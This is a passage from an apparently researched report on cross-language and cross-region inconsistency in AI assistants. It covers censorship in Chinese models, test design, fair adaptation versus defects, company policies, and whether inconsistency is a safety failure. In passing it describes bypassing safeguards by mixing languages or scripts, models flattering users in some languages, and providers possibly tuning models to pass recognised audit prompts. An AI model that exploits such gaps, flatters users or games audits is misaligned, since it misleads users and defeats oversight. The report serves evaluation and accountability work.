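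The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. In a later CAISI test with more questions, the rates for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking were 7% in English and 26% in Chinese. CAISI's results call for some caution because the US government competes with China over AI, but Naseh and colleagues independently found restrictions in DeepSeek's weights.

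One result seems to contradict this. *Relative Bias* (2025) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to several models. The version of R1 on DeepSeek's website answered differently from the other companies' models in all ten categories of question, but a copy hosted by Amazon did not. On American politics, neither version stood out.

The findings may conflict because the studies chose different questions. *Relative Bias* averaged results over a broad set, while Naseh and colleagues selected prompts that R1 was known to avoid. If a downloaded model gives a slanted answer to about one question in 20, as V3.1 did in CAISI's English test, its average over 100 questions could look normal.

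Lipphardt and colleagues compared the two versions directly, using DeepSeek V3.

| Answers | DeepSeek's own service | Researchers' server |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive or partial, all topics | 26.8% | 23.2% |
| Complete refusals, all topics | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Moderated in any way, religion in China | 41.4% | about 24% |

These figures come from the detailed results. The paper's abstract gives the opposite direction, apparently by mistake.

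DeepSeek's hosted service and the downloaded copy of its model differed little over all topics combined. On religion in China, the service moderated about 17 percentage points more than the copy. But the copy still moderated far more than GPT-4o mini, which had the lowest rate on these statements, 1.7%. So a substantial part of DeepSeek's caution on this topic came from the model's weights, and the hosted service added more. This split is approximate, since the two versions may have used different settings and the researchers did not repeat the queries.

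A developer's country can therefore affect users whom its laws don't cover. Someone in Stockholm who downloads a Chinese model avoids the company's filters but still gets whatever the model's training left in its weights. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, tested models built on Chinese ones and found that developers had struggled to remove this influence. Further training sometimes removes it, however. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, which developers had built from the first, said the evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in such facilities.

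### How to test region alone

There is very little controlled evidence on the effect of region alone. The Oversight Board kept the user's location fixed in Australia, and Wang and Suresh did not vary location. Lipphardt and colleagues and Pal varied it, but through VPNs and developers' interfaces. None of these studies shows whether two people with the same kind of account, using the same app on the same day, get different answers because they are in different countries.

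A better test would keep everything else the same:

- **Account and access.** Both users need the same type of account and the same app. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, found systematic differences in moderation between the web and developer versions of Gemini and ChatGPT.
- **Model and date.** The requests should go to the same model version at nearly the same time, alternating between countries. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that companies' moderation can change without any public record.
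- **Language and text.** Every prompt should be identical, in one language, in a new conversation with memory and web search turned off. A separate test could turn search on, since local search results might change the answer.
- **Repeated runs.** Each prompt needs many runs in each country to establish the noise baseline.

The user's apparent location and the country of the account should vary separately, because a service might use either.

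| | Request from Germany | Request from Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| **German account** | Refusal rate | Refusal rate |
| **Singaporean account** | Refusal rate | Refusal rate |

A difference across a row would show the effect of the user's location, and a difference down a column that of the account's country. People who are physically in each country should send the requests, since a service may recognise a VPN and treat it differently. The company would also have to disclose or fix the server's location, because a difference could otherwise come from the hardware in one data centre.

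The number of runs needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates p and q, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)² independent answers per country. For rates of 20% and 25%, that is about 1,090 answers per country, or 109 prompts with ten runs each. For rates of 20% and 22%, it is about 6,500.

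The test should also include a question whose correct answer depends on location, such as which number to call for an ambulance. If both users get the same number, the service probably did not pass the location to the model. In that case, identical refusal rates would not show how the model responds when it receives the location.

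## When is a difference a defect and when is it fair adaptation?

A difference between two answers is fair if the users differ in a relevant way, the system has good evidence of that difference, and neither user ends up worse informed or less protected. Many differences between answers in different languages don't meet these conditions, because a prompt's language is weak evidence of where a user lives and even weaker evidence of what they believe. The hardest cases arise when a country's law requires a company to leave something out.

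### What makes two cases alike?

Aristotle held that justice means giving equal shares to equals, and lawyers still say that courts should treat like cases alike. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1961 that this rule is incomplete, because any two people are alike in some ways and different in others. Nobody can apply the rule before deciding which of those ways matter.

When a person in Germany and a person in Singapore both ask how to grow cannabis at home, their location matters to the legal part of the answer but not to how much light the plant needs. It therefore makes more sense to compare the two answers claim by claim than to ask whether they should match as a whole.

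Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, sorted public issues in a similar way before judging answers about them. Their annotators first decided whether an issue was global or regional, depending on whether it stayed relevant outside its original culture. They then decided whether a recognised legal, scientific or ethical standard applied (consensus) or not (pluralism). The questions in this table are invented examples.

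| | Consensus | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| **Global** | Is slavery wrong? | Should rich countries admit more refugees? |
| **Regional** | How old must a voter be in Brazil? | Should Japan change its pacifist constitution? |

On consensus issues, the annotators checked that an answer kept to the accepted position, gave no excuses or advice for illegal or harmful acts, and did not select facts to slant the reader's view. On pluralism issues, they checked that it respected local laws and feelings, included the relevant viewpoints, and did not push one side. An answer that failed any check failed overall.

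This is a useful way to divide up the problem, but people can disagree about how to sort a topic. Chen and colleagues note that people may see LGBT issues as a matter of individual rights in the United States and of traditional morality in many Arab countries. One annotator might call this a global disagreement, while another might see a separate consensus in each region. The classification would determine which standard the answer has to meet. And if a country's law bans one of the relevant viewpoints, no answer can pass the checks for both local law and missing viewpoints.

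### The case for giving everyone the same answer

Some questions, such as when an Ohio voter must register, have the same right answer whatever language they are asked in.

Uniformity also protects people who can't see what others receive. A user who gets a vague reply in Telugu doesn't know that an English speaker got a clear warning, so she is unlikely to complain. If the company promises everyone the same protection, an auditor can compare the two answers and show that it has broken the promise.

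A system that adapts is also harder to predict and test. If a company lets answers vary across 20 languages and 50 countries, it has 1,000 combinations to test. Running 500 prompts ten times each for every combination would take 5 million answers. If answers could vary only by language, the same test would take 100,000.

These arguments are weaker when a question has no agreed answer, because a uniform answer then has to reflect some particular group's view. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns against aligning every model to a "Silicon Valley default". *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that many models lean towards the views of wealthy, liberal, white American men. Publishing a model's principles makes such a lean easier to criticise but doesn't remove it. Pourdavood (2026) points out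 in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that specific groups of people write those principles, and that the model may reflect their culture.

### The case for adapting

Laws differ between countries, so an answer about tax or tenancy that ignores the country is of little use. Manners differ too, and the same sentence can sound friendly in one language and cold in another, so a word-for-word translation may change the tone the writer intended.

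Reasonable people also disagree about morality. Isaiah Berlin argued that genuine values such as liberty and equality can conflict, with no common scale for weighing them. John Rawls argued that free people who reason carefully will still disagree about religion and how to live. Sorensen and colleagues cite both in support of pluralism. If Berlin and Rawls are right, a model that gives everyone the same verdict on whether to leave a job to care for an ageing father takes a side that many reasonable people reject.

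To show how far such judgments differ, Chen and colleagues had a Gemini model simulate ten people from different national backgrounds and judge whether 500 question-and-answer pairs expressed appropriate values. The simulated German and Russian judges agreed on fewer than 70% of the pairs. This is weak evidence about real Germans and Russians, because one model simulated every judge and may have relied on stereotypes.

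People also disagree within countries, so a system that gave each country its majority view would replace one imposed default with about 200. For example, it might give a woman who wanted to refuse an arranged marriage the same advice as the relatives she was trying to resist.

The differences between languages also don't seem to follow such moral disagreements, since they tracked neither national cultural values in Amayuelas and colleagues' data nor Swiss voting patterns in Barmettler's. A developer therefore can't assume that a difference between languages reflects respect for culture.

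### Three kinds of pluralism

A developer who wants a model to respect disagreement has to decide what that means. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims, which lead to very different answers when a user asks whether adult children should take in their ageing parents.

| Aim | What the model does | Answer to the question about parents |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents the whole range of reasonable answers | Explains the main views and the reasons for each |
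| Steerable pluralism | Answers faithfully from a chosen perspective | Answers as a Confucian would, if the user asks for that |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Says yes 70% of the time if 70% of that population says yes |

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that a public finds acceptable. It is the easiest of the three to reconcile with giving consistent answers, because a model can present the same range of views in every language. However, deciding which views belong in that range is difficult.

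Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population agrees with it. A developer may add restrictions, for example on safety. Without them, a falsehood that a government had taught most of its citizens could count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger of false balance and suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has.

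*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses distributional pluralism as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where x is the question, y is an answer and g is the group of people. The model's probability of giving the answer, P_M, should be close to the share of people in the group who would give it, P_H.

A model that gives each answer as often as people in a population would give it is useful for simulating a survey but unsuitable for personal advice. If 70% of the population would say yes, two people who ask the model the same question will get opposite answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It is also unclear which population a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match.

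Steerable pluralism depends on someone choosing the perspective a model answers from. Developers often use it to fit a model to a particular culture, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. The answer should be faithful to the chosen perspective, but *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* stresses that a change in output doesn't prove that it is. Different advice in Hindi doesn't by itself show that a model represents Hindi speakers, who may never have asked for a Hindu or an Indian point of view. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad categories encourage stereotypes because they ignore differences among the people in them.

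### What a prompt's language reveals about the user

A prompt's language is good evidence of which language the user wants to read, but how well it indicates the user's country depends on the language. Spanish is an official language in about 20 countries, and people write to assistants in English from almost everywhere. Zulu points much more clearly to South Africa, though a Zulu speaker may live in London.

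German is an intermediate case. Germany has about 84 million people, Austria about 9 million and the German-speaking part of Switzerland more than 5 million. If people in all three use an assistant equally often, an assistant that assumes every German prompt comes from Germany will be wrong for about one user in seven.

Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, recorded a case where such a guess matters. She ran 12 prompts in six European languages on Claude Sonnet 4.6, three times each. One prompt asked for emotional support, and the model gave a crisis line number only in German. It was the number for Germany's Telefonseelsorge, but Austria's crisis line is 142 and Switzerland's is 143.

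Whether to act on a guess depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Let p be the probability that the guess is right, b the benefit of a specific answer over a general one if the guess is right, and h the harm if it is wrong. Acting on the guess is worthwhile when pb > (1 − p)h, or equivalently when p > h/(b + h). For a polite form of address, the benefit and harm might be about equal, so a guess that is right more than half the time is good enough. For a crisis line, a wrong number might do nine times as much harm as the right number does good, so the guess would need to be right more than 90% of the time.

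If the system states what it has assumed about the user, a wrong guess does less harm, so the system can act on weaker evidence. For example, if the answer begins "In Germany, you can call", a reader in Vienna can see that the number may not be hers.

A user's language is weak evidence of what they believe. Suppose 60% of people who speak one language think that families should care for ageing parents at home, compared with 40% of those who speak another. A system that tailored its advice to the majority view in each language would misjudge 40% of users, while guessing at random would misjudge 50%. A bilingual user would also get different advice depending on which language she typed in, even though her beliefs had not changed.

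### Four tests

The arguments for uniformity and adaptation suggest four questions to ask about any difference between answers. Each can give the wrong result if used alone.

A difference passes the **relevance test** if the context changes the correct or most useful answer. This applies Hart's point directly, because someone must name the fact that makes the two cases different. The test quickly identifies most plain errors, such as a deadline that changes with the language, because no such fact explains the change. But "useful" can be stretched. A company could say that praise is more useful to users who expect it, or that silence about a massacre is useful to users whose government punishes discussion of it. The test works better if the answer has to be useful for the user's own purpose, such as deciding whether to invest.

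**Is the context good evidence of what this user needs?** A difference between answers can be relevant in principle and still rest on a bad guess about the user. Under this test, what the user has said counts for more than location data, which counts for more than language. The objection is that a system that never guesses gives bland answers. When Baluta asked in Romanian how to honour an elderly relative who had died, Claude did not mention *parastas* (an Orthodox memorial service), *pomană* (food given away in memory of the dead) or *colivă* (a sweet wheat dish for such occasions). She considers this a failure of cultural adequacy.

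Many Romanian users would want an answer to include Orthodox customs, though not every Romanian speaker is Orthodox. The model could mention the customs as options without assuming the user's religion, and an atheist would lose only a few seconds reading about them. Adding information needs less evidence about the user than removing it, because users can ignore an addition but can't notice what is missing.

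**Could the company defend the difference if it disclosed it to users?** Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test for politics in 1795, arguing that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the principle behind them could not be made public. The test is good at exposing condescension. A company could openly say that it gives local emergency numbers, but it would struggle to justify criticising business plans less in Hindi.

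However, people disagree about what is defensible, and some censors may be proud of their work. The explanation should therefore satisfy the users who receive less, rather than the company or the government. Disclosure also can't cover differences that nobody intended or noticed. Anthropic found that Claude's values vary between languages in ways the company "didn't deliberately choose".

The **protection test** is whether the difference leaves some users less informed or less protected. It is based on results, so it also covers accidental differences. Answer length alone doesn't show whether users are less informed. In Baluta's data, French answers averaged 266 words and German answers 205, but the German answers may contain the same information. In the study of election answers, the Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones but left out more.

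A company could also pass this test by making every answer equally bad. If its AI refuses medical questions in Telugu but answers them in English, the company could remove the inequality by making it refuse them in English too. The test should therefore compare each answer with a good answer as well as with what other users get.

Trivial differences can fail the relevance test and still not need fixing. For example, rounding on a server may change an answer from "Queens, New York" to "New York City" for no relevant reason, but it leaves nobody worse informed.

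### What OpenAI and Anthropic say

OpenAI has the more definite public policy. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) describes a programme that adapts ChatGPT to particular countries, starting with a pilot for students in Estonia that uses local curricula and teaching methods. Under this policy, localization may affect language or tone, but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented".

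OpenAI promises that if a law forces it to omit information, it will state in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It will also mark anything it adds. These promises cover products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT.

The policy refers to OpenAI's published rules for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), which gives each rule a level of authority. Users and developers can implicitly override rules at the lowest level, "guideline". Localization may not override any rule above that level, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

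The rule on presenting an objective point of view is above guideline level, so localization can't override it. But the rule that no topic is off limits, which uses the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests as its main example, is only a guideline, so localization could override it. In that version, OpenAI's protection against silence on political topics therefore depends on other rules, such as the one on objectivity and the ban on steering users by omitting viewpoints.

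Other companies that build products on OpenAI's models have more freedom, because OpenAI encourages but doesn't require them to follow its principles on localization. The *Model Spec* gives an example in which a developer is allowed to make the model argue against affirmative action, and notes that the user may not know about the instruction.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version in October 2026, organised around five values. It includes a default on following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the main principles, including the one on localization, are unchanged, and that the new version tells models to use a user's history and context without overgeneralising. This is sensible, but a model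 still has to decide which society's norms are relevant to a Spanish prompt from an unknown country.

Anthropic has made no comparable commitment. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character the company wants its model to have, and relies heavily on judgment. It describes values such as warmth, caution and honesty, but Anthropic acknowledges that the document does not say how they should vary across languages. The company is not sure how much of the variation it has measured is desirable.

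Anthropic offers two explanations for the differences between languages. Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language, which could be fair adaptation, or training may have worked better in some languages than in others, which would mean some users are getting a worse product. The company suggests asking users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions. Decision quality is probably the best measure, since people may trust and enjoy an assistant that flatters them.

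Anthropic has also begun to consult religious, philosophical and cultural communities, and hopes these conversations will inform the constitution. They may help it decide what good behaviour looks like in different traditions, although religious leaders do not speak for everyone who shares their language.

OpenAI's rule is easier for outsiders to check, but Anthropic is more candid about how little anyone knows. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write such documents, so neither company has much outside help.

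### Can tone and substance be separated?

OpenAI's rule works only if a company can change the tone of an answer without changing its substance. Sometimes this is easy. Choosing between the formal and informal German words for "you", for example, changes no facts. When Baluta asked Claude to explain neural networks, in German it compared learning to throwing darts, in Romanian to recognising wines, and in French to estimating apartment prices. Each comparison can illustrate the same idea of improving through repeated correction, though Baluta worries that such choices could reproduce stereotypes.

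Differences in emphasis are harder to classify. Suppose a business plan has three serious flaws. One answer lists them first and then praises the idea. Another opens with four sentences of praise, mentions one flaw as "something to think about" and leaves out the other two. Every sentence in both answers may be true, but someone who reads the second will think the plan is better. The *Model Spec* counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a form of steering, so OpenAI can't treat emphasis as only a matter of tone.

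Local curricula raise the same problem. An Estonian school course will probably spend more time on Estonian history than a British one, so students learn different things even if every fact is correct. This difference is still easy to defend, because schools choose their curriculum openly and students can ask about anything else.

Keeping the tone identical across languages can also change the substance. Readers in one language may expect polite criticism and take "this part of the plan needs some work" as a serious warning, while readers in another may be used to blunt criticism and take it as mild. To give both groups the same impression of the plan, the system has to use different words.

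The best test is therefore to compare what readers believe after reading the answers. A company could give each answer to people fluent in its language and ask them to list the plan's main problems and estimate its chance of success. If both groups find the same three flaws and give similar estimates, the answers differ only in tone, but if the Hindi readers find only one flaw and are much more optimistic, the substance has changed.

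The two groups may also use rating scales differently, so both should first rate a few plans with known outcomes. Even then, the result describes only typical readers. A Hindi speaker who has spent years in a Moscow bank may read polite criticism differently from most Hindi speakers.

Tone and substance overlap, but a company can still set a workable boundary between them. Facts, risks, recommendations and the level of confidence in them should stay the same when the tone changes, but forms of address, illustrations and the amount of small talk can vary.

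### Five cases

The table gives the results of applying the four tests to five requests.

| Request | What may differ | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency number | The number | The user gets one that works where they are |
| Feedback on a business plan | Politeness and choice of examples | The flaws and the overall judgment |
| An account of a government | How much background the answer explains | The events, the evidence and the main criticisms |
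| Help with something illegal in one country | The legal warning, and sometimes the help | The user learns that the law matters |
| A medicine dose | Product names and volumes | The safe amount of the drug for that patient |

Answers to a request for an emergency number should vary because the correct number depends on where the user is. The user's language isn't enough to establish that, since a tourist in Paris who asks in Japanese needs France's 112, not Japan's 119. The system should use the user's location if it has it. If it doesn't, it is better to list the most likely numbers by country and then ask where the user is, because asking first could waste time in an emergency.

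Baluta interprets the German crisis line as a sign that Claude had adapted to German institutions. But the United States and Italy have crisis lines too, so the protection test suggests instead that the German answer was the most useful for someone in Germany and the answers in the other five languages gave their readers less help. The evidence is one prompt and one assessor's judgment, so it doesn't show how often the gap occurs.

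Praise for a business plan is a harder case. In Anthropic's example, Claude is warmer about the same plan in Hindi than in Russian. Language matters for how best to phrase a criticism, but not for whether the plan will make money. Language is also poor evidence that this particular user wants encouragement, and a request for blunt feedback should override any assumption about Hindi speakers.

A company could publicly defend gentler phrasing, but not easily defend telling one user that the plan was ready for investors and the other that it was not. So the gentler answer is acceptable if both users learn about the same flaws, but it is a defect if it leaves them out and the Hindi speaker risks her savings as a result.

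An account of a government should contain the same main facts in every language. A foreign reader may need an explanation of how a parliament works, but a country's own citizens have at least as much reason to know what their government has done. The *Model Spec*'s example of a good answer about Tiananmen Square describes the 1989 protests and massacre and mentions China's censorship. Its examples of bad answers either refuse to answer or describe the square as a landmark and national symbol.

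Deciding what is balanced is harder. The *Model Spec* tells the model to give views attention in proportion to their "acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict where state media have shaped both public opinion and the text that models learn from. If acceptance means acceptance within one country, the government's account will get more space in answers in that country's language, and the balance will change from place to place. Evidence is the safer standard for what happened, though acceptance is more useful for describing what people think about it.

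A legal ban on certain information is the most serious complication. Under OpenAI's policy, the user would see what type of information the company had removed and why. This passes much of the disclosure test, though the user is still less informed than people elsewhere. It is better than silent omission because someone who knows that something is missing can look for it. But if a government banned the notice as well, which it might, the company would have to break the law, withhold the whole answer, leave the market or break its promise to users.

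Advice on illegal conduct can fairly differ between two cannabis growers when one of them faces a severe penalty. The right advice depends on which country's law applies, and an English prompt doesn't reveal that. If the country is unclear, the model can answer that some countries allow a few plants while others punish growers harshly.

Whether it should also refuse the grower in Singapore is less clear. A company has reason not to help people break the law where it operates, and a refusal may keep the user out of prison. But it gives Germans the same instructions, and a warning would let an adult decide for himself. If the company refuses, it should tell him the law is the reason, so he doesn't mistake a legal rule for a judgment about the plant.

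The case for following local law is much weaker when the user needs protection from that law. A man in a country that punishes gay sex might ask how to avoid HIV. His legal danger justifies adding a warning about privacy, but it doesn't justify withholding the medical advice unless the company has no lawful way to give it. Without that advice, he would be less protected than a man who asks elsewhere.

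A child needs the same dose of medicine whatever language the parent speaks. The *Model Spec* lists wrong doses as an error in carrying out a task, so cultural differences can't excuse them. But an identical answer can still be dangerous, because syrups differ in strength between countries. A common dose of paracetamol is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 240 milligrams for a child of 16 kilograms. A widely sold British syrup contains 120 milligrams in 5 millilitres, so the parent should give 10 millilitres. A common American syrup contains 160 milligrams in 5 millilitres, so 10 millilitres would contain 320 milligrams, a third too much.

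The amount of the drug should therefore stay the same while the volume varies with the product. The parent's language doesn't show which product they have, and even their country may not, because families bring medicines home from abroad. To answer safely, the AI should state the dose in milligrams and ask for the strength on the label before converting the dose to millilitres. It may also follow the national guideline on how often to repeat the dose, if it names the country.

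## When does inconsistency count as a safety failure?

An inconsistency is a safety failure if it causes serious harm or lets someone cause it. For example, a model might refuse to explain in English how to make a nerve agent but explain it in Swahili. Most differences in phrasing and tone are at most problems of quality or fairness. But even harmless variation can weaken the evidence that a system is safe, because a company can test only a few of the conditions in which people use it.

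Calling inconsistency a safety failure affects which problems a company fixes first. People could reasonably limit the label to cases of serious harm, treat most variation as a matter of quality or fairness, or apply the label to any variation the company does not control.

### Only serious harm counts

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US government's standards agency NIST, adopts an international definition of a safe system as one that does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. NIST gives the most urgent priority to risks of serious injury or death. Its definition supports a narrow use of the word "safety", though it doesn't rule out calling smaller problems safety failures.

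The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) also concentrates on severe harm, specifically from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes how people could exploit weaker safeguards in some languages, for instance by mixing two languages in one prompt or writing one language in another's script.

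The best argument for a narrow definition is that safety teams have limited time. Suppose tests find 10,000 flips, of which 20 involve weapons or poisons, and a team can investigate 100 a month. If it picks them at random, it will reach a dangerous one about once every five months. If it looks first at requests that could lead to deaths, it will cover all 20 in the first month.

However, a team often can't tell which variation is dangerous until it investigates. If a filter can't read Telugu script, the first sign may be a rude joke that it should have blocked, but the same fault would also let through a request for a poison. A company that records only serious harm would learn about the fault too late. It can avoid this by investigating the causes of minor flips while still reserving the word "safety" for the serious ones.

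A narrow definition also leaves out some serious harms. A citizen who misses an election because an AI gave them the wrong deadline loses the chance to vote, but not life, health or property.

### Most variation is about quality or fairness

NIST lists reliability, safety and fairness as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. If a model criticises business plans less in Hindi than in Russian, Hindi speakers get worse advice. Hindi speakers who know about business are best placed to fix this, and they may have no experience of safety work.

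Calling every difference a safety failure could also hide how safe a system is. Suppose a company finds 1,000 unwanted changes of tone and ten cases where the system helped with weapons. If it fixes only the tone, it can report that safety failures have fallen by 99%, although all ten weapons cases remain. The label might also encourage the wrong remedy, since a team that treats varying advice as dangerous may train the model to refuse more questions.

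The main weakness of this position is that safety often depends on reliability. NIST itself describes "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and places it underneath the other characteristics in its diagram. A safeguard that works in English but fails in Telugu is unreliable, and for some requests that makes it unsafe.

A difference between answers can be both unfair and dangerous, so calling it a fairness problem doesn't make it less urgent. For example, if a model warns English-speaking parents about an overdose but leaves the warning out in Zulu, Zulu speakers get a worse service and their children are at greater risk.

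### Any uncontrolled variation counts

The broadest position rests on an argument about evidence:

1. A company tests a model with particular wordings, in particular languages, on a particular serving stack.
2. It finds few or no dangerous answers.
3. It tells customers or regulators that the model is safe wherever they use it.
4. Its claim assumes that the model behaves about as well in the conditions it did not test.
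5. If answers vary for reasons the company neither controls nor understands, it has little basis for that assumption.

With 20 wordings of a request, 20 languages and three serving stacks, there are 1,200 combinations, so testing only one leaves more than 99.9% of them untested.

This argument shows that a claim of safety lacks support, not that the claim is false. How much support it lacks depends on how often failures occur and whether they tend to occur together.

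### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a dangerous request has 50 variants, and the model gives harmful help with each one 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that the model gives harmful help with at least one variant is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

| Number of variants | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

The 64% chance of at least one harmful answer applies to someone who tries all 50 variants, or to a company that claims none of them fails. An ordinary user who sends one variant has a 2% chance of getting a harmful answer. A tester who tries 50 independent prompts has a 36% chance of seeing no failures.

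Results for real variants are not independent, because the variants go to the same model, with the same safety training and often the same filters. A model that has learned to refuse anything about nerve agents will probably refuse most wordings, but many wordings may succeed for a newer poison that its training barely covered. Larsen's results show this clustering, since most requests for copyrighted text were unstable and none about self-harm were.

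In each row of the next table, the average failure rate is 2%, but the failures are related in different ways.

| How the failures are related | Chance that at least one of 50 variants fails |
|---|---|
| Every variant of every request fails independently | 64% |
| One request in ten is borderline, with each variant failing 20% of the time, and the rest never fail | 10% |
| All 50 variants of a request fail together or none does | 2% |

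Clustering makes it less likely that a randomly chosen request has any variant that fails. But for the borderline requests in the middle row, at least one of the 50 variants will almost certainly fail, and someone who wants a dangerous answer can look for those requests.

Clustering also affects how many variants a tester has to try. Testing one wording in one language reveals every failure if all variants fail together, but finding rare failures takes many variants if they fail independently. A company therefore needs to know how often failures coincide, which it can find out by sending the same requests in several wordings and languages and on several serving stacks.

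### Is the tested system still the one in use?

Even a thorough test describes the system only as it was when tested. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, come closest to defending the broadest position. They point out that a safety claim has two parts: that a certain system passed a test, and that people who use the same model name will reach that system. They call a claim "unbound" if nobody can reliably check the second part.

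With ordinary software, an auditor can publish a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, and anyone can check whether their copy produces the same code. Users of a hosted AI model never receive the file, so they can't make this check. The model's name refers to a combination of weights, system prompts, filters, software and hardware, and the company can change any of these without changing the name.

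In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so a researcher who had measured its honesty a few days earlier could not tell whether the result still applied.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether OpenAI's own labels could solve the problem. Some of the company's responses include a "system fingerprint", a code meant to identify the configuration that produced them. Between March and May 2026, they sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names (69,600 observations in total), using the same account, temperature 0 and a fixed seed.

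| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Model names that include a date are supposed to refer to fixed versions, but even the steadiest of them returned 37 fingerprints in two months. OpenAI has since begun to phase out the fingerprint field, and its newer interface doesn't include it.

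These results show that an outsider can't use the fingerprint to confirm that a test still applies. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint means, so a change in it doesn't establish that the model's behaviour changed. The fingerprint might change when a request goes to a different machine running the same weights. Kadadekar's corrected estimate that batching changed only 0.16% of safety labels suggests that some technical changes have very little effect on refusals.

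Ristea and Mavroudis accept that an unbound claim may still be true, which is the strongest objection to calling all uncontrolled variation a safety failure. If a company replaces a chip and the model still refuses the same requests, nobody is less safe. Under the broadest definition, every hosted model would be failing almost all the time, and the label would not help anyone decide what to fix.

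Such a change is better described as a gap in the evidence, which the company can close by testing again. The gap becomes serious when the possible harm is grave and the company has no plan to retest. Ristea and Mavroudis propose two ways to detect such changes. Secure hardware could sign each response with proof of the configuration that produced it, but this needs the provider's cooperation. Outsiders could instead send regular test prompts and look for changes in the responses, though a provider that recognised the prompts could tune its model to pass.

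### How long does an audit stay accurate?

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated a fairness audit to find out how quickly its results went out of date. Models read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in their university and their name, which signalled gender and origin. In each run, a model judged every one of 216 founder profiles 25 times. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in all.

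Only one of the four models in the first audit, a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and through the same route a year later. Its overall pattern of bias had changed (p = 0.005), even though the prompts were identical character for character. The table shows three of the nine effects, in standard deviations of the amount invested.

| Advantage in GPT-4.1's investments | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
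|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university over a less prestigious one | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman over man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name over white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The advantage for elite graduates fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. The October run gives a rough idea of the baseline noise, and the advantage changed ten times as much in a year as in the following five weeks.

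But none of the nine changes is certain individually. The 900 answers about French founders in each run involved only six names, with 150 answers per name. If all 900 answers count as independent, the disappearance of the French advantage looks highly significant. But 150 answers about one name give a precise measure of the model's reaction to that name and little information about other French names. When Facchini treated the names as the independent units and corrected for testing nine effects, no single change remained significant. The evidence that the pattern as a whole had changed still held up.

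Other models were less steady over five weeks. The advantage Claude Fable 5.1 gave elite graduates rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and this change passed the stricter test. Facchini repeated each model's run only once, so the rise could be a lasting change or ordinary variation between runs.

The direction of the main bias was much more stable than its size. Elite graduates had an advantage in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five companies' models. The 2025 audit's finding that these models favour elite graduates still held, although Facchini doesn't claim that the preference is unfair. An expired audit can therefore be a useful warning about similar models but give the wrong figure for the model in use.

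It can also lead an auditor to check the wrong thing. DeepSeek's older model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite graduates 33 points more often but gave those it funded only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported a large improvement.

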